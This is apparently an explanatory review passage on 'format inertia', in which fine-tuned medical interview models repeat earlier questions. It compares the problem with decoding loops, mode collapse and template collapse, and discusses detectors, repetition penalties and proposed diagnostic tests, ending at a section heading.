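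Briefly retraining a model on a few long interviews could test whether training on skewed data made it forget the skill. If the content score recovered almost at once, the skill was probably hidden rather than lost. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) suggests that 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes are often enough to reverse spurious forgetting. That is a rule of thumb from a single-author company paper, but it gives an idea of the scale. The medical corpus has 111 interviews of the maximum length, so the test wouldn't need new data.

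A quick recovery would be harder to interpret here than in the biography experiment, because the model might be learning the skill afresh. Practising on long interviews about coughs could teach it to ask better late questions about headaches, whereas practising on one invented person can't reveal another person's birthday. Graf and colleagues found that multi-turn performance can improve even when multi-turn conversations make up less than 5% of the preference-tuning data, so a little practice can improve performance whether or not a model had the skill before.

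Two changes would make the test more convincing. Researchers could retrain the model on long conversations about something other than medicine, such as planning a trip, because these can't teach it what to ask a patient. They could also give the same retraining to a model that never interviewed well and compare how quickly the two improve. Research on human memory has long treated faster relearning, called savings, as a sign that something survives from earlier learning.

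Another test is to weaken the fine-tuning. If W₀ stands for the frozen starting weights and Δ for the change that the QLoRA adapter (the added parameters) makes to them, researchers could run the model with

W(s) = W₀ + sΔ

for values of s between 0 and 1. At s = 1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at s = 0 it is the starting model. Frozen weights don't prevent forgetting by themselves, because the model's answers depend on the sum. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that models trained with this kind of adapter tend to forget less than fully fine-tuned ones but still lose earlier abilities.

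Results from full fine-tuning suggest that an intermediate value of s might work well. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and measured the damage on nine other benchmarks. Blending the weights from before and after fine-tuning repaired about 76% of the damage on average and kept more than 97% of the accuracy on the target task. If some value of s gave an interview model both good format and good questions, its developers could repair it with little effort.

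Turning down the adapter wouldn't settle whether the skill was hidden, because doing so brings back the original model's behaviour. The skill would return even if the full-strength adapter had completely destroyed it. The edit that Palit and colleagues made to OLMo would be more informative. The adapters in the medical study had a rank of 32, so they changed each weight matrix in at most 32 independent directions. Researchers could remove the largest direction, compare the result with that of removing a random one, and see whether useful late questions returned while the model kept the format.

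Abro and Tahir propose a different edit, which keeps the largest directions and discards the many small ones as noise. It would not change these adapters, because its cut-off is a multiple of the median size across all directions. These adapters use only 32 directions out of a thousand or more, so both the median and the cut-off are zero.

The remaining test changes the model's input but not its weights. At turn 10, researchers could replace the full conversation with a short summary of everything the patient has said, then ask the fine-tuned model for its next question. If the question is useful, the model can still work out what is missing from a patient's history but has trouble doing so from a long transcript. If the model asks about onset again even though the summary contains the answer, that would suggest that the skill itself is damaged. It could also mean that the short input looked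 like the start of an interview and prompted a typical opening question. To check for this, researchers could state in the summary that the interview is nearly over.

There is some reason to suspect the transcript, because fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to find information far back in its input. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on step-by-step solutions to maths problems and then asked them to retrieve an item from a very long text. With 256,000 tokens of text, one model's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. Copying back only the weights that determine where the model directs its attention improved retrieval without retraining. On a harder version of the test, this raised a smaller model's accuracy from 65.4% to 76.4%.

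These were hybrid models, in which only a few layers handle most of the long-range retrieval, and the texts were more than a hundred times as long as a medical interview. Training on short material also doesn't always cause this harm. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on short examples preserved a model's performance on long inputs.

The published experiment closest to the summary test used a model with no special fine-tuning. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which models build web pages over several turns, limited how much of the conversation Claude 4 Sonnet could see. The model's results improved but stayed far below its single-turn results. A study of format inertia would also have to run the summary test on the starting model, because a summary might help any model by removing clutter and old questions to copy. Only a larger improvement in the fine-tuned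 model would suggest that fine-tuning had made a skill harder to reach.

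## How does it differ from being stuck in a loop of words?

A decoding loop happens within one output and usually runs until the program cuts it off. Format inertia spans separate outputs that each end normally, and the repeated question is often reworded. The two can overlap, because Lim and colleagues also saw a model produce exactly the same question twice in a row.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give an exact definition. A sequence of tokens w₁, w₂, … is in a loop of length n if there is a starting point T such that

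wₜ = wₜ₊ₙ for every t ≥ T.

In a loop of length n, each token from some point on equals the one n places earlier. In the sequence A B C D C D C D …, the loop starts at the third token and has length 2.

Modern language models have been prone to word loops from the start. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They generated the rest with beam search, which looks for a continuation with a high overall probability. The model mentioned the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then kept repeating its name. Sampling from the full range of tokens avoided the loop but produced nonsense. As a compromise, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus or top-p sampling, which picks at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least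 p.

Researchers found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. This self-reinforcement held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measures it by feeding a model the same sentence written 100 times and tracking the average probability of the tokens from one copy to the next.

Two later studies looked for the cause inside the network. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, found a small set of units that became more active as repetition continued. Switching them off stopped the repetition in at most about a quarter of looping texts, so they are only part of the explanation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that some attention heads lock onto the repeated text at the end of the output. Each new copy adds more of the same text for them to attend to.

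| | Decoding loop | Format inertia |
|---|---|---|
| What repeats | a string of tokens | a question or its pattern |
| Where | within one output | across separate turns |
| Wording | identical | often changed, sometimes identical |
| How it ends | usually at the length limit | each question stops normally |
| Higher temperature | usually fewer loops | untested |
| Repetition penalty | often fewer loops, sometimes damaged text | untested |

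A decoding loop and a repeated interview question end differently because the model has different text to copy. A model ends its output by producing a special stop token. In a decoding loop, that token would break the pattern, so self-reinforcement makes it less likely. In an interview, every earlier question ended with a stop token, so a model that copies an earlier question also copies its ending.

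### When a loop can no longer end

Self-reinforcement makes a loop likely to continue, but not certain. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, express the chance that a loop survives for m more copies as a product:

P(m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ,

where Qⱼ is the probability of completing the j-th further copy, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.999, the model completes one more copy 98% of the time but 50 more copies only 37% of the time.

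Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to prevent repetition, can remove that way out. With p set to 0.9, a token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only candidate left, so the program picks it every time. The loop is locked once every token in the repeated string is that probable. Chen and Wang tested eleven open models on sentences and short structured passages, repeated up to 200 times. Under top-p sampling, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten repetitions. None locked when the program sampled from all tokens.

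Locking usually takes more repetitions than an interview contains. Half of the ordinary sentences had locked after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. An interview that starts repeating itself at turn 10 and ends at turn 12 contains only a few repetitions of any question. A model with format inertia could probably still ask a different question at turn 12, even if it is unlikely to.

### The same loop from two different prompts

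Mahaut and Franzon asked whether identical loops always have the same cause. They took 16,000 human-written sentences, cut each to its first 50 characters, and had the open model Pythia-1.4B continue them with greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations contained repetition, and the researchers kept these as "natural" prompts. For each one, they built a second prompt consisting only of the looping string, written twice. This demonstrates copying, much as examples in a prompt demonstrate a task.

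The model produced the same string after both kinds of prompt. The string had a high probability from the start after a natural prompt, but after a copying prompt its probability started low and rose steeply around the second copy. Part of the initial gap comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers chose natural prompts that already led the model to the string, while the copying prompt opens with the string and no context.

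The attention heads also differed. After natural prompts, nearly all the heads pushed slightly toward continuing the loop, and none pushed strongly against it. After copying prompts, a few heads supplied most of the push toward continuing, while some others pushed increasingly toward leaving the loop. Two heads were active in both cases, but after natural prompts they peaked only once the text contained two copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can start in one way and continue in another once there is something to copy.

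The two conditions also responded differently to sampling. One natural prompt was a line advertising a download of a Justice League film. With greedy decoding, the model went on to repeat a similar line about *Mortal Kombat*. With top-p at 0.2, it repeated a line about the Justice League film instead, and at 0.6 it wrote something else. After the matching copying prompt, it repeated the *Mortal Kombat* line at every setting up to 1.0. In general, when the prompt already contained several copies, the model kept reproducing the same string in the copying condition but produced more varied text in the natural condition.

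A model that repeats its own interview question partly resembles each condition. The earlier questions give it examples of the layout to copy, but if they were all different, they are also examples of asking something new each time. The model could therefore be copying the layout, while the repeated content arises more like a loop after a natural prompt. If so, resampling the turn-10 question at a higher p should keep the layout but often change which old topic comes back.

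That is a guess based on a small model that was not trained as an interviewer. Mahaut and Franzon tested only the Pythia family, and the two conditions looked much more alike in its smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

### Loops of meaning

Some loops begin before any string repeats. *Circular Reasoning* used 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long division to hundreds of digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Some models got stuck on strings of digits and others on whole statements. The statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. In one test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had statement loops on 45% of the problems, while no ordinary instruction-tuned model had them on more than 3%.

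To find repetition of meaning, the researchers represented each sentence by the model's internal state at that point and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. Before a statement loop, the sentences began to fall into the same clusters in the same order, though their wording still differed. Many of these sentences started with "Wait" or "But" and expressed doubt about the previous step. A monitor that tracked the internal states flagged 64% to 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition began, typically about 40 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

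The reworded stage is the closest thing in research on loops to format inertia. In both cases the model returns to a point it has already covered, and a search for repeated strings misses the repetition. However, the reasoning models were failing to solve a problem, and they had thousands of tokens in which to move from reworded repeats to exact ones. An interview model asks one short question and then waits for the patient to reply.

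Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe another case in between in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* They asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When the smallest model listed the 88 constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly correct, but every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans". The numbering stayed correct throughout. This case has at least three of the four marks of format inertia. The fourth depends on whether the missing constellations were rare in Gemma's training data, which is unknown.

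When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer outputs, the larger Gemma models had a different problem. The models used thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing the same uncertain fact without settling it. The researchers call this "doom looping" and think it may happen when a model can't recall a fact precisely. The headache interview doesn't depend on that kind of recall.

### Why loop detectors miss a repeated question

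No finite output can show that a pattern would continue forever, so researchers count repetitions instead. Pipis and colleagues, for example, classified a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times.

Suppose an interview model asks the same question, with the same options, in all 12 turns. Any 30-token string from that question appears once per turn, or 12 times in the transcript. The detector only flags strings that appear at least 20 times, so it would miss this repetition even though the last 11 questions were useless. It would also miss the repetition in a 15-turn interview like the one in VDoc.

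Lowering the threshold to two copies would catch identical questions if the question and its options totaled at least 30 tokens. It would still miss the headache example, because "When did you start feeling sick?" and "When did the symptoms start?" share no continuous string longer than "When did". A detector that matched strings that short would flag every healthy interview, because each turn contains the same field labels.

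Other detectors need fewer copies but have limits of their own:

| Detector | Rule | What an interview transcript would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | a 30-token string at least 20 times | at least 20 turns |
| Hiraoka and Inui | a 10-token string three times, evenly spaced, within 100 tokens | three copies of a question very close together |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | a string of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row at the end | three identical exchanges in a row, each no longer than 40 tokens |
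| Chen and Wang | a string of at least 4 tokens five times in a row, covering at least 60 tokens | five identical exchanges in a row |
| Xu and colleagues | little variety, high compressibility, and at least 2,480 of 2,500 allowed tokens | an output that runs almost to the limit |

For the two rules that require copies in a row, a different reply from the patient breaks the pattern even if the model repeats its question exactly. If the detector checks each question as a separate output, each one is a short, well-formed text with nothing repeated in it.

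Lazaridis and colleagues have a second rule that catches lists like the one of constellations. It ignores the numbering and flags four consecutive lines with the same content. But it only compares the words, so it would miss four questions about onset that are worded differently.

### What temperature and repetition penalties would do

Raising the temperature usually reduces decoding loops but doesn't always remove them. Chen and Wang generated 360 structured outputs, such as tables and JSON records, with each of two models and no top-p limit. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit in 53 of them and Llama-3.1-8B in 40. At a temperature of 1, Qwen3-4B did so in 24 and Llama-3.1-8B in none. In *Circular Reasoning*, loops of digits persisted at a temperature of 1 even with a mild repetition penalty.

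No one appears to have published a similar test of format inertia. Raising the temperature may help less with format inertia, because one unexpected token can break a word loop but may only change how a question is worded. The text-game agents in the study of conversational inertia kept imitating themselves at a temperature of 0.8.

Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens already in the text, which is a problem for an interview model because it has to repeat its format in every turn. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier use of a token. Suppose the amount is 0.5 and the count covers the whole conversation. By turn 10, the label "options" has appeared nine times, so its score falls by 4.5, which divides its odds by 90. A word used once, in an earlier question, loses only 0.5, which divides its odds by about 1.6. The penalty would therefore suppress the format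 much more than the stale question.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes how stronger repetition penalties suppress loops but also harm formatting and fluency. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a multiplicative penalty to 1.30, where 1 means no penalty, the refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus", and 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code. At 1.15, the code was unaffected. A strong penalty could also spoil a fixed phrase such as the required polite ending of a Korean interview question.

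*Don't Repeat Yourself* evaluates DRY, a method meant to avoid this. DRY penalises a token only if it would extend a string that has already appeared, and the penalty grows with the length of the match. To protect formatting, a match can't continue across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang show that, as a result, the penalty never gets large enough to break a locked loop if the repeated text has only a few tokens between such marks. In their free-running tests, all 199 loops that persisted despite DRY had at most seven tokens between marks.

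Interview questions in YAML are full of these marks. With DRY's default settings, the penalty on a token that extends a match of M tokens is

0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2), for M of at least 2.

Suppose each word is one token, and a model that has already asked "When did the symptoms start?" begins to ask it again. The opening quotation mark resets the match, so "When" and "did" get no penalty. The penalty is then 0.8 for "the", 1.4 for "symptoms" and 2.45 for "start". If "start" had a probability of 90% before the penalty, and none of its rivals were penalized, its probability would fall to about 44%.

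By then the question is already about when something happened. The model might write "begin" instead of "start", which breaks the exact match but gives the doctor no new information. A penalty on repeated text could turn an exact repeat into a reworded one and make the failure harder to detect. This example is in English, and the word choices would differ in Korean.

### Is the cause in the data or the network?

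Researchers disagree about where decoding loops come from. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces them to the training data. Across five datasets, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. Output became less repetitive when the researchers kept the model from attending to repeated words during training.

Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most likely next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. He then counted how often the model ended up repeating a single token forever.

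Models of similar size trained on the same text behaved very differently. Pythia-160M got stuck in this way from 43% of the starting pairs, and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%. Larger versions of both showed the same contrast. Most models in the two families drifted toward the newline token, but only the Pythia models stayed there. So something besides the training text and the number of parameters affects whether a model gets stuck. Vera Zúñiga doesn't identify this factor, and he stresses that comparing finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training data.

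We can learn little about interviews from his measurement, because a prompt of only nine tokens can change the result completely. The data explanation is also hard to apply to format inertia. Skewed and uniform training gave different results, so the data do matter, but probably not because the doctors' interviews were repetitive.

### When the same question comes twice in a row

The identical questions at turns 11 and 12 in Lim and colleagues' opening example are the hardest case to classify. Two copies are too few to show a loop, but they could be the start of one. If the model kept asking the same question and the patient kept giving the same answer, the whole transcript would satisfy Mahaut and Franzon's definition, with n equal to the length of one exchange.

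Both kinds of repetition could share some mechanisms. When Hiraoka and Inui switched on their repetition neurons in the middle of a normal text, the model typically didn't start repeating the same few words. In their printed example, it finished its sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention. A model that repeats an earlier question behaves similarly. Rigid layouts may also encourage repetition. In Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and in none of its prose, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured outputs and 7% of its prose.

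Unlike an ordinary decoding loop, a pre-consultation conversation includes replies from the patient, which the model didn't write and which should give it a way out of the repetition. But a patient who answers the same question honestly will choose the same option again. After two such exchanges, the conversation contains two identical copies of the question and answer, as many as Mahaut and Franzon used to demonstrate copying.

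## How does it differ from a loss of variety across answers?

Mode collapse is a loss of variety across separate answers to the same request, whereas the repeats in format inertia appear within a single conversation.

Mode collapse makes a model's questions alike across interviews, while format inertia makes the model repeat itself within a single interview. If a model interviewed the same headache patient 100 times, for 12 turns each time, mode collapse would lead it to open nearly every interview the same way, and format inertia would lead it to repeat its question from turn 4 at turn 10.

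In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) measured similarity across answers by averaging Jaccard similarity, a measure of word overlap, over pairs of poems that one model wrote in the same form and on the same subject. Lim and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to measure repetition within an interview, comparing each question only with earlier ones in that interview.

Some researchers, such as Du and Tanaka-Ishii in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026), also apply "mode collapse" to looping within a single text. By that usage, a decoding loop is a kind of mode collapse, and format inertia might be too.

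### Can a model have one without the other?

A model that asked every headache patient the same 12 useful questions in the same order would have severe mode collapse but no format inertia. If it instead opened every interview differently, but at turn 10 always repeated the question it had asked at turn 4, it would have format inertia and little mode collapse.

There is some evidence for the first combination in Gemma-3 4B, one of the models that Lim and colleagues fine-tuned. Matthews and Hamilton had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, a habit that a reader of one poem would not notice. Gemma-3 4B used "plea" in 53% of its poems, while no model outside the Gemma family used it in more than 2%. The most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up about half of its rhymes, the highest share of any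 model. Yet before fine-tuning on interviews, the same model asked useful questions on 87% of turns. Poems and interviews are very different tasks, so this is only a loose comparison.

The reverse combination, in which a model repeats itself within an interview but varies across interviews, is still hypothetical. Lim and colleagues didn't compare questions between interviews, so it is unknown whether their fine-tuned models also lost variety from one interview to the next.

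A model can have one failure without the other because, in a conversation, its earlier output is part of its input. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, found that 20 leading models produced much less varied answers than human writers, but that regenerating answers in context could increase variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models write several stories in one shared context, with an instruction to make them different. The stories became more varied, though still less so than those of the same models before instruction tuning. So a model that tends to give the same answer can often give a different one when the first is already in its context. An interview model with format inertia repeats its earlier questions even though they are always in its context.

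The effect of model size also seems to differ. Springer and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion, and found that larger models gave more varied answers before instruction tuning and generally less varied answers after it. In the interview study, the content score dropped less in larger models, although that trend may be noise. Springer and colleagues also found that more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further, whereas eight times as much skewed interview data made no clear difference.

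### Which stage of training removes the variety?

Developers usually train a model in several stages after pretraining, and which stage reduces variety the most depends partly on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through 13 published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

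Two versions of the model, Think and Instruct, both went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, which taught the model to favour the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the written-out reasoning. The table shows the changes as percentages of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

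| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data. Fine-tuning on the wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think's fine-tuning had removed. But the two versions also differed in their teachers, use of reasoning and starting points, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. Both versions ended up with similar variety, and the researchers conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety falls more than how much remains at the end.

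The interview study's results also depended on the fine-tuning data, specifically on its mix of conversation lengths, which Karouzos and colleagues didn't examine.

The Olmo models' answers became less varied in meaning, while their wording often became more varied. On a story-writing task, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only the wording would conclude that the stories had become more varied.

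Losing variety isn't always bad, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. On a set of school maths problems, the pretrained model was right 56% of the time and Think was right 93% of the time. When Karouzos and colleagues removed the wrong answers and measured variety again, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, so nearly all of it came from eliminating errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. An interview model may likewise do well to ask every headache patient when the pain began, but asking the same patient again after a full answer has no such benefit.

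### Chat markers can narrow the output too

The format of the prompt can also reduce variety. Chat models receive messages inside a "chat template", a set of markers that show who is speaking and where each message starts and ends. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a random piece of news 1,024 times. With a plain instruction, the headlines covered subjects including sports, health and politics. With the full chat template, they were overwhelmingly about science.

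Across five models and nine tasks, the plain instruction gave more varied output than the chat template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the variety score on one story-completion task rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 with the plain instruction. Yun and colleagues then removed the template's structure in steps. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" left the output less varied than the instruction alone did. Raising the temperature also added less variety with the chat template than without it.

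Dropping the markers makes a model worse at following instructions if it was trained with them. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned, the score for following instructions fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A version fine-tuned without the markers scored 0.31 and gave answers about as varied as those from the plain prompt. The model could therefore follow instructions without the markers, as long as the format was the same in training and use.

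Karouzos and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that developers can't fix the loss of variety at the time of use alone. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, but variety hardly changed. This is good evidence that the reasoning step wasn't suppressing variety, but it doesn't rule out that other changes to the prompt could restore it, as one did for Yun and colleagues. Both results make sense if training teaches the model a narrow range of answers that the chat markers trigger.

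The rigid layout of earlier interview questions may be a similar cue, but the results with the uniform set suggest that format isn't the only cause of the repetition. Yun and colleagues compared separate responses and didn't test whether a model's questions grow more alike over a conversation.

### A narrow habit or a lost ability?

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes "default collapse" from "steerability". In default collapse, a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. Steerability is the model's ability to adopt another perspective when told to. A model can have a strong default and still be fully steerable.

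Dierking and colleagues used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model toward each side of six such value differences, in separate runs. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data. With more training, they also became worse at choosing the other side on request. Both effects extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training.

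In most of these failures, the model also couldn't recognize which answer matched the requested view. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned Llama models whose steerability had fallen to near zero, using only recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. But the recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so some of the gain may have come from practice on similar wording.

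Format inertia looks more like a loss of steerability than a narrow default. The patient's earlier answers should change the model's next question, but they no longer change it enough. However, those answers guide the model only implicitly, whereas Dierking and colleagues told their models outright which view to take. It is also unknown whether an interview model that repeats a question can still detect that the patient has answered it.

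### Varied output that ignores the input

Answers can vary and still have little to do with the request. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found this problem, which they call template collapse, in agents trained with reinforcement learning that write out some reasoning before each action. The reasoning differed from one attempt to the next but came to depend less and less on the problem the agent was given.

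To describe it, they use entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. If an output is equally likely to be any of four things, its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Let X be everything the model sees before it reasons, and let Z be the reasoning it writes. Then

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z | X).

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning across all inputs. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains once the input is known, such as the variety across repeated attempts at one problem. The mutual information, I(X;Z), is the part that depends on the input.

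The table shows the difference using an interview with four equally common patients and four possible questions. The last column uses Wang and colleagues' names for the four combinations of high and low values.

| Which question each patient gets | Total variety | Dependence on the patient | Variety for one patient | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random one of the four | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | template collapse |
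| Their own fixed question | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | compressed reasoning |
| The same question as everyone else | 0 | 0 | 0 | low-entropy collapse |
| A or B at random for two patients, C or D for the others | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | diverse reasoning |

Total variety is 2 bits both when the questions are random and when each patient gets their own. A developer who looked only at that number couldn't tell an interviewer that ignores its patients from one that fits every question to the patient. Developers who monitor entropy during training typically watch the variety for one patient, which can mislead too because it is highest when the questions are random.

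The table also shows that mode collapse can occur without template collapse. When each patient has their own fixed question, repeated interviews with one patient always produce the same question. This is complete mode collapse, but it isn't template collapse because the question still depends entirely on the patient.

A partial drift toward random questions can remove most of their dependence on the patient. If each patient gets their own question half the time and a random one of the four otherwise, dependence falls from 2 bits to about 0.45. Wang and colleagues prove a general limit: if a fraction α of the output comes from a source that ignores the input, at most 1 − α of the original dependence remains. In this example the limit is 1 bit, more than twice the actual value.

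### Guessing the problem from the reasoning

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate dependence with a retrieval test. They take a batch of P problems and several pieces of reasoning written for each. For every piece, they calculate its probability under each problem in the batch,

L(i, k, j) = log p(Zᵢₖ | Xⱼ),

where Zᵢₖ is the k-th piece of reasoning written for problem i. The test picks the problem j that makes the reasoning most likely and checks whether it is the true one. If the reasoning contains no trace of its problem, the test succeeds by chance, at a rate of 1/P. That is 1.56% with 64 problems and 12.5% with eight. With the four patients, it would succeed 25% of the time if the questions were random and every time if each patient had their own.

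The researchers also use a continuous version, which compares the reasoning's probability under its own problem with its average probability under all the problems in the batch. The difference approaches zero when the reasoning would fit any of the problems equally well. These estimates depend on the scoring model and the problems in the batch, so the entropy identity is only a conceptual guide to them, as Wang and colleagues note.

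Most of the experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, which involves crossing a slippery grid. Without countermeasures, retrieval accuracy fell early in training, before the success rate did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high. The reasoning also became shorter. In the study's closest parallel to format inertia, some runs followed the required output format almost perfectly while their reasoning depended little on the problem.

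*Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a similar collapse in models that reason before translating. Reasoning about texts from 15 subject areas had an average similarity of 0.89 under reinforcement learning alone and 0.51 with the paper's own training method. The lower similarity doesn't prove that the reasoning became more relevant, since random variation would also reduce it.

### Why would training erase the dependence?

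Wang and colleagues blame problems on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. In their training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt counts for or against a way of reasoning according to how far its reward is above or below the average. If all the attempts earn the same, there is nothing to learn from comparing them. Formally, the size of the learning signal from problem x has an upper limit:

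‖g(x)‖ ≤ C × √Var(R | x),

where Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for that problem and C depends on how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its weights. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure earns 0. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, the square root is 0.5. If only one succeeds, it is about 0.24, and if all of them succeed, it is zero.

Training also includes two regularisation terms that don't depend on the reward. One penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and the other encourages randomness. When Wang and colleagues sorted problems by reward variance, the learning signal from the task grew with the variance, but the strength of the regularisation stayed about the same. In their account, regularisation dominates on low-variance problems and gradually erases the differences between the model's responses to different problems.

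To test the role of reward variance, researchers trained four models on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the problems ranked by that variance. The model trained on the highest quarter solved 21.1% of the test puzzles, and the one trained on the lowest solved 11.0%. Their measure of dependence fell from 0.95 to 0.73. This is better evidence than a correlation, but a model often solves low-variance problems almost always or almost never, so the quarters may also have differed in difficulty.

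The evidence against regularisation is weaker. A penalty for moving away from the original model should preserve some dependence on the problem, because the original model's reasoning depended on it. Wang and colleagues argue in an appendix that this holds in principle. In another appendix, runs that used either kind of regularisation as a countermeasure kept their dependence while the baseline lost it, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues' explanation would suggest.

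Their remedy is to skip the uninformative problems. Before each update, they rank the problems by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for, say, 90% of the total. With one standard training method, this raised the average success rate over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, where success rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. But with another training method, results on FrozenLake got 3 points worse. Filtering works best when problems differ a lot in their reward variance. When FrozenLake's ice was so slippery that moves were mostly random, the variance reflected luck and the benefit almost disappeared.

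Across runs with different amounts of filtering and regularisation, the best measure of dependence had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while measures of entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Dependence was therefore the better guide to success, but its correlation was modest, and individual runs could show the opposite pattern. Reasoning can apparently reflect the problem closely without helping to solve it. In a comparison of filtering methods on Sokoban, the run with the highest retrieval accuracy (91%) had the lowest peak success rate (16%), and the run with the lowest retrieval accuracy (36%) had the highest peak success rate (45%).

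### What would this measure in an interview?

Wang and colleagues studied reasoning text under reinforcement learning, so applying their ideas to format inertia is an inference. The cause they propose doesn't apply directly, because supervised fine-tuning has no rewards to compare and the model can learn from every question a doctor asked. The measure of dependence is more promising, but it has to be modified first.

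In RAGEN-2, the input X includes the model's own earlier output. At turn 10 of an interview, X would include the model's nine earlier questions as well as the patient's answers. A model with format inertia depends heavily on those questions, because it repeats them, and only weakly on the answers. It could therefore look very responsive when measured against the whole conversation.

Suppose a model asks each of four patients a different question at turn 2, then repeats each patient's question at turn 10. The turn-10 question identifies the conversation perfectly, so the dependence is 2 bits. All of this dependence comes from copying, but it is as large as for a model that fits its question to each patient.

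The measure has to separate the earlier questions, Q, from the patient's answers, A. A standard rule of information theory does this:

I(Q, A; Z) = I(Q; Z) + I(A; Z | Q),

where Z is now the next question. The last term measures how much the answers affect the next question once the earlier questions are fixed. In the copying example it is zero, because the turn-2 question already determines the one at turn 10. To estimate it, researchers would need conversations with the same earlier questions but different answers. Comparing ordinary transcripts would mix the two sources of dependence again.

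Even this term can't identify format inertia by itself. A paper questionnaire with 12 different questions stays the same whatever the patient answers, so the questions' dependence on the answers is zero at every turn. But the questionnaire has no repeated questions, and each one may still give the doctor new information.

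## How can one tell which failure a model has, and what repairs it?
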